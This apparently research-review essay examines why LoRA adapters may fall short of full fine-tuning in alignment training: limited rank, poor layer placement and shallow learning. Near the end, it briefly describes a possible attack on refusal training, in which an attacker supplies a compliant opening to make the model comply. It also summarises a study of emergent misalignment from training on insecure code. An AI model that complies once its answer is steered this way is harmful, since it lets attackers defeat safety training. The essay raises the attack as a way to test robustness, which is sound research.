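Comparing methods at an equal alignment gain assumes that the restricted method can reach that gain, but sometimes it can't. The adapter may have too little capacity for the new behaviour, it may be in layers where training can't easily produce that behaviour, or it may learn a shallower behaviour that looks the same on narrow tests. These problems need different remedies, and raising the adapter's rank directly addresses only the first.

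### Running out of room

The clearest evidence that an adapter can run out of capacity comes from the supervised experiments in *LoRA Without Regret*. Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass through Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, or through part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. For each rank, they tried a range of learning rates and plotted the lowest loss across those rates at each step.

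With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. With lower-rank adapters, it followed the same line at first and then fell more slowly, with the slowdown generally starting soonest at the lowest ranks. Because the loss kept falling, a developer who waits for the curve to flatten could fail to notice that an adapter is already short of capacity.

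LoRA adapters of different ranks learn similarly at first because LoRA divides its update by the rank, r. The product BA is a sum of r rank-one updates, and the first training step is expected to change each of them in the same way. Dividing by r turns the sum into an average, whose expected value doesn't depend on the number of terms. A short run can therefore make rank 1 look as good as rank 256 even when a longer run would show a difference.

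The size of the dataset gives a rough idea of when an adapter will run out of capacity. The total loss during the first pass through the data, measured in bits, is an upper limit on the capacity needed to memorise it, and is usually about 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B can hold about 6 million bits, so it could memorise about 6 million tokens. A set of 100,000 answers with 500 tokens each has 50 million tokens and would need a rank of about 8. This estimate is probably too high, since a model can learn to answer new requests without memorising old answers. Thinking Machines leave open how much capacity that kind of learning needs. Morris and colleagues' smallest adapter has 208 bits and can hold very little of a set of worked solutions, which fits its weak results in supervised training.

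*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found a much smaller shortage of capacity on narrower tasks. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from two of the four businesses in their data. Compared with rank 64, rank 8 raised the loss on new examples by 0.006 to 0.010 nats, and rank 16 raised it by 0.003 to 0.006. A difference of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct tokens about 1% less probability on average. Going from rank 64 to rank 128 changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats.

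Some of the shortfall at rank 8 may come from the training settings rather than the limited capacity. O'Neill and colleagues kept the learning rate and α fixed across ranks, so LoRA multiplied its update by 4 at rank 8 and by only 0.25 at rank 128. They didn't search for the best learning rate at each rank. They also measured only loss in this experiment.

Rank 64 didn't quite match full fine-tuning either. In 72 comparisons with the same model, task and batch size, full fine-tuning always reached an equal or lower loss, although LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the improvement. The average gap shrank from 0.008 nats in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 in one with 32 billion. This is consistent with larger models needing fewer trainable parameters, but a larger model also has a larger adapter at the same rank.

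The small difference in loss did not clearly worsen the models' behaviour. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models for one to eight passes and scored their answers with the businesses' own tests, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. Those tests are lenient, because the researchers had revised the training examples until the examples passed them. General instruction following declined by similar amounts under both methods as training went on. Rank 64 is a loose restriction that leaves 3% to 13% of the parameters trainable, and in these runs it did not weaken the new behaviour or help preserve general instruction following.

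Raising the rank doesn't always close the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell further behind as they increased the batch size, the number of examples behind each update. The gap was about the same at every rank, so a lack of capacity can't explain it. The likely reason is that a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, where the gap was also smaller, so developers can largely avoid the problem by keeping batches small. But a comparison that uses large batches could wrongly suggest that an adapter is too small.

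### Rank and the quality of preference tuning

Loss on example answers is only a stand-in for how people would judge a model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, measured the effect of rank on preference tuning more directly. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B on conversations and then used DPO on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with preference ratings. A lower β in DPO weakens the pull towards the starting model. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 5.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 8.3% on Arena-Hard. These are the win rates afterwards, with another language model as the judge:

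| Method | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, β = 0.01 (%) | Arena-Hard, β = 0.01 (%) | AlpacaEval 2, β = 0.005 (%) | Arena-Hard, β = 0.005 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 | 11.3 | 5.3 | 11.9 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.3 | 13.5 | 7.1 | 13.5 |
| Full | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 25.2 | 45.5 | 26.9 | 46.7 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 22.0 | 41.5 | 18.0 | 36.1 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.5 | 37.3 | 25.0 | 42.5 |
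| Full | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.1 | 31.0 | 6.1 | 9.7 |

The learning rate mattered far more than the rank. At the lower rate, both adapters barely improved on the starting model, and at the higher rate, full fine-tuning did much worse than either adapter. A researcher who tried only one rate could have concluded, depending on the rate, that LoRA is useless for preference tuning or clearly better than full fine-tuning. Raising LoRA's rate to 2 × 10⁻⁵ or more lowered its scores again.

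With the best settings for each method, restricting capacity moderately reduced the gains. On AlpacaEval 2, rank 8 achieved 77% of full fine-tuning's gain and rank 128 achieved 91%. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 86% and 89%. Rank 8 did better than rank 128 at a β of 0.01, but worse at 0.005. The lower β pulls the model less strongly towards its starting point, which may allow larger changes that need more capacity. With only one result per setting, the reversal could also be chance.

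The rank-8 adapter probably didn't run out of storage. Each comparison carries one bit about which answer people prefer, so even a million comparisons would supply only a million bits about preferences. The adapter had 19 million parameters and, at 2 bits each, could store about 38 million bits. This count isn't a strict limit, because DPO also exposes the model to the text of the answers, but it suggests that training difficulties are a more likely cause of the shortfall than a lack of storage.

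Other preference experiments also found little effect of rank. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) used DPO to make four models safer or more helpful when they carry out tasks with tools. Ranks 16 and 64 gave roughly the same results. The training data covered only 72 tasks, and the researchers lacked the memory for full fine-tuning, so both ranks could have fallen equally short.

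An adapter large enough to learn people's preferences can also learn the flaws in the data. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model tested in *BA-DPO* (2026), DPO amplified a bias in the training comparisons about as much with a rank-32 LoRA adapter as with full fine-tuning, when LoRA's learning rate was ten times higher. At forty times the full fine-tuning rate, LoRA amplified the bias more.

The largest of these studies, *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2024), offers less evidence about rank than its size suggests. The researchers ran more than 300 experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tried ranks 32, 64 and 128 for supervised fine-tuning and 8, 16 and 32 for DPO, then used the best rank for each, 64 and 16, throughout. They report no scores for the other ranks and did no full fine-tuning.

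The supervised adapters had four times the rank of the DPO adapters but fewer trainable parameters, because they covered only two attention matrices in each layer, while the DPO adapters covered all seven of the layer's main matrices. In Mistral-7B, the rank-64 supervised adapter has about 27 million trainable parameters and the rank-16 DPO adapter has about 42 million. The difference in rank therefore doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning needs four times the capacity of DPO. When Thakkar and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on harmlessness data, DPO improved its score on a toxicity test much more than supervised fine-tuning did. The wider placement of the DPO adapters may have contributed.

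Northen and Wang (2026), in *Bioalignment*, attribute better alignment to a higher rank, but their evidence is weak. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to rate biological solutions to engineering problems more favorably. For each of 50 problems, the model estimated the chances of success of several approaches, and the score was the average for biological approaches minus the average for synthetic ones. Training raised the score from −0.141 to 0.028 at rank 16 and to 0.067 at rank 32, but the rank-32 run also used twice the learning rate, so either change could explain the difference.

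The difference may also be noise. Late in one training run, the score varied between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 0.036, almost as large as the gain from rank 32. Another run, listed with the default mixture of training data, scored 0.082, higher than the rank-32 run. The format of the data affected the score more than rank did. Training on questions and answers raised the score to 0.102, while training on plain scientific text left it at −0.008.

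### Adapters in the wrong layers

An adapter can have plenty of trainable parameters and still learn poorly because of which layers they are in. In Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention layers has about 250 million parameters, and a rank-128 adapter on the MLP layers has about 240 million. Thinking Machines found that the attention adapter learned clearly less well, and that adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not help further. Attention-only adapters also did worse on a small set of reasoning examples and in reinforcement learning on mathematics. Both tasks should need far less capacity than a rank-256 adapter has, so the adapters' placement explains these results better than their capacity does.

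One possible reason lies in how training on one token affects the prediction of another. If a small step with learning rate η makes token i more likely, the log-probability of token j changes by about

η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

where gᵢ and gⱼ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The product is a sum over all the trainable weights, so the layers with the most weights usually contribute the most, and in these models those are the MLP layers. Adapters on every layer keep this sum close to its value in full fine-tuning, so the two methods begin by learning in nearly the same way. Attention-only adapters leave out the largest part of the sum.

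Adapters on the attention layers alone are sometimes enough. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer used them at rank 8 and matched the win rate of a fully fine-tuned PPO model. In Northen and Wang's experiment, the choice between attention and MLP adapters changed the score by only 0.010. Lin and colleagues had to add attention adapters to reach a reasonable reward at low rank. This may be because their learning rate was low, and adapting more matrices changes the model more at a given learning rate.

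The depth of the trained layers can matter even more. Zhu, Xie and colleagues applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B while training only one or three layers at the top or bottom of the model. Before DPO, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.1%. Training the top layer raised it to 4.0%, and training the top three to 4.1%. Training the bottom layer alone raised it to 14.9%, compared with 20.2% for training the whole model. The top three layers have three times as many weights as the bottom layer, but training them produced only about a twelfth as much gain.

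A change near the bottom can alter the input to every later layer, while a change near the top can adjust only the last steps of the computation. This may explain the result, but Zhu, Xie and colleagues used the same learning rate for all four partial runs, and the top layers might do better with a different one. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's refusal training, however, adapters in the middle third of the model gave the best trade-off of the three positions, so developers may need to test placement separately for each behaviour.

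### Learning a shallower behaviour

A model can also appear to have learned a behaviour when it has learned only its surface features. Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* that LoRA mostly taught models how to begin an answer and which stylistic words to use. They tuned Llama 2 and other pretrained models on instruction sets with 1,000 to 326,000 examples. To find what had changed, they checked how highly the original model ranked each token a tuned model wrote, given the same preceding text.

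A model fine-tuned with LoRA usually chose the same token the original model would have chosen. The exceptions were mostly words such as "However" and "typically", and the two models' predictions differed most in the first 5% of each sentence. Full fine-tuning changed predictions for all kinds of words throughout the sentence. LoRA models trained on a whole dataset scored about the same as those trained on 1,000 examples.

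LoRA changed the models less deeply than full fine-tuning and did less damage. Models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples gave more factual and helpful answers than fully fine-tuned models trained on up to 326,000. The fully fine-tuned models tended to copy phrases from training examples on related subjects. When asked what causes the northern lights, one model described good places to see them, because its training data contained an answer about where to see them. In a sample of false or unhelpful phrases, human experts traced 87% of those from fully fine-tuned models to such examples, compared with 14% of those from LoRA models.

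The training data also contributed to these errors. Answers in one of the instruction sets were long and detailed, and models trained on them continued their answers beyond the facts they had learned. When Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4 shorten those answers, models fully fine-tuned on the shorter versions made fewer false statements.

The learning rate casts doubt on a larger part of the result. Ghosh and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best rate was about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻³ for LoRA, which is roughly 33 times higher, while Thinking Machines found a ratio of 10. The best rates vary with the data and the adapter, but by either ratio LoRA received much weaker training. The runs on 1,000 examples lasted only about 94 steps. Preliminary evidence from Thinking Machines suggests that LoRA needs about 15 times the full fine-tuning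 rate in runs that short, because LoRA's B matrix starts at zero and takes time to grow.

Ghosh and colleagues also found no substantial difference between LoRA ranks from 2 to 32, as one would expect if the learning rate, rather than the adapter's capacity, was limiting LoRA.

Later experiments show that models can learn much more than style with LoRA. Prashant and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B learned nearly as many invented facts with LoRA as with full fine-tuning, though the LoRA training substantially weakened its older abilities. More data also helps when the rate is high enough. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of fresh examples at rank 64, the loss on new examples fell by about 20% on one task and 8% on another. They measured loss rather than the quality of open-ended answers, so this result doesn't directly overturn the earlier finding about data.

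A shallow change can be enough if the pretrained model already has the knowledge and only has to present it as an assistant would. It is inadequate when the behaviour has to hold in situations that the training examples and tests don't cover. Refusal training that gives every answer the same opening sentence may fail in this way. A model could learn to produce that sentence and score well on ordinary harmful requests, yet comply if an attacker makes its answer begin differently. This is an inference, which could be tested directly by supplying a compliant opening and checking whether the model still refuses.

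Besides testing LoRA, Zhu, Xie and colleagues added one new layer at the bottom of the model and trained only that layer, which has 222 million parameters. With DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, this method and full fine-tuning both raised the MT-Bench score for the first turn of a conversation from 7.43 to 8.21. On the second turn, full fine-tuning raised the score from 7.01 to 7.80, while the added layer lowered it to 6.70. In one case, the model solved a puzzle about parked cars, but when the user then asked it to list the cars' colours in order, it wrote about popular car colours instead.

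They blame the training data, which contained only single-turn conversations. That can't be the whole explanation, because full fine-tuning on the same data improved the second turn. The restricted model may have learned to produce a single answer that users like without taking the earlier conversation into account. The problem was specific to this model, though, since in three others the two methods differed by at most 0.15 points on the second turn. Training the added layer also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.2% to 72.7%, a large alignment tax despite the small number of trained parameters.

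Too little capacity can even make the learned behaviour broader. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied this effect in Qwen2.5-32B with adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. As the rank rose, general misbehaviour fell almost to zero, while insecure code became more common, as it was after full fine-tuning. Weaker training at higher ranks is an unlikely explanation, because it should have made insecure code rarer too.

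The paper suggests that a larger adapter has room to build a separate mechanism for the trained skill, while a small one does better by strengthening a general character the model already contains. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, and two smaller models showed hardly any general misbehaviour at low rank. Intruder dimensions are another sign that low-rank training can reach a different kind of solution.

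Refusal training could go wrong in a similar way. With a small adapter, a model might learn to be reluctant in general more easily than it learns which requests are dangerous. This too is an inference, and Coalson and Hong's results don't support it, since their LoRA models answered more harmless requests than the fully fine-tuned ones. But their adapters had rank 128, which is too large to test the idea.

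### Which alignment data need more room

The best evidence of a need for high rank comes from large supervised datasets with varied answers. Training on answers from people or other models should also take more capacity than training on the model's own answers, to which it already assigns high probability. By the same reasoning, a pretrained model should need more capacity than one already tuned as an assistant. Both are inferences, though the second fits Vergara-Browne and colleagues' finding that much shorter programs were enough after post-training.

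Learning to refuse in a fixed form takes very little capacity, at least in the larger reasoning models that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained with rank-1 adapters. They failed with Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, so the same rank may not be enough for a small model. Learning from preference comparisons seems to take more capacity than learning refusals but less than learning from large instruction sets, since rank 8 produced most of the gain from full fine-tuning and rank 128 produced somewhat more.

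Rules with many exceptions and instructions that a model has to keep applying throughout a long conversation probably need more capacity than a fixed refusal. This is also an inference, because none of the rank comparisons above tested such data separately.

An adapter may need still more capacity when it is trained for several aims at once. Thakkar and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and scored it on the toxicity test, where higher is better. The untuned model scored 1.27. It scored 2.17 after training on helpfulness data alone, 3.52 after harmlessness data alone, and −0.03 after both together. They suspect that the two kinds of data gave conflicting answers to similar prompts. Too little capacity for both aims could also explain the low score, and repeating the training at several ranks would help to distinguish these explanations.

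A developer can use the same approach to diagnose a weak result. If a higher rank closes the gap with full fine-tuning when each run uses its own best learning rate, the adapter was probably too small. If moving the adapter helps without adding parameters, its position was the problem. Shallow learning is harder to detect because the usual scores look good. Detecting it requires tests that differ from the training data, such as later turns of a conversation, unfamiliar wording or an answer that has already begun the wrong way.
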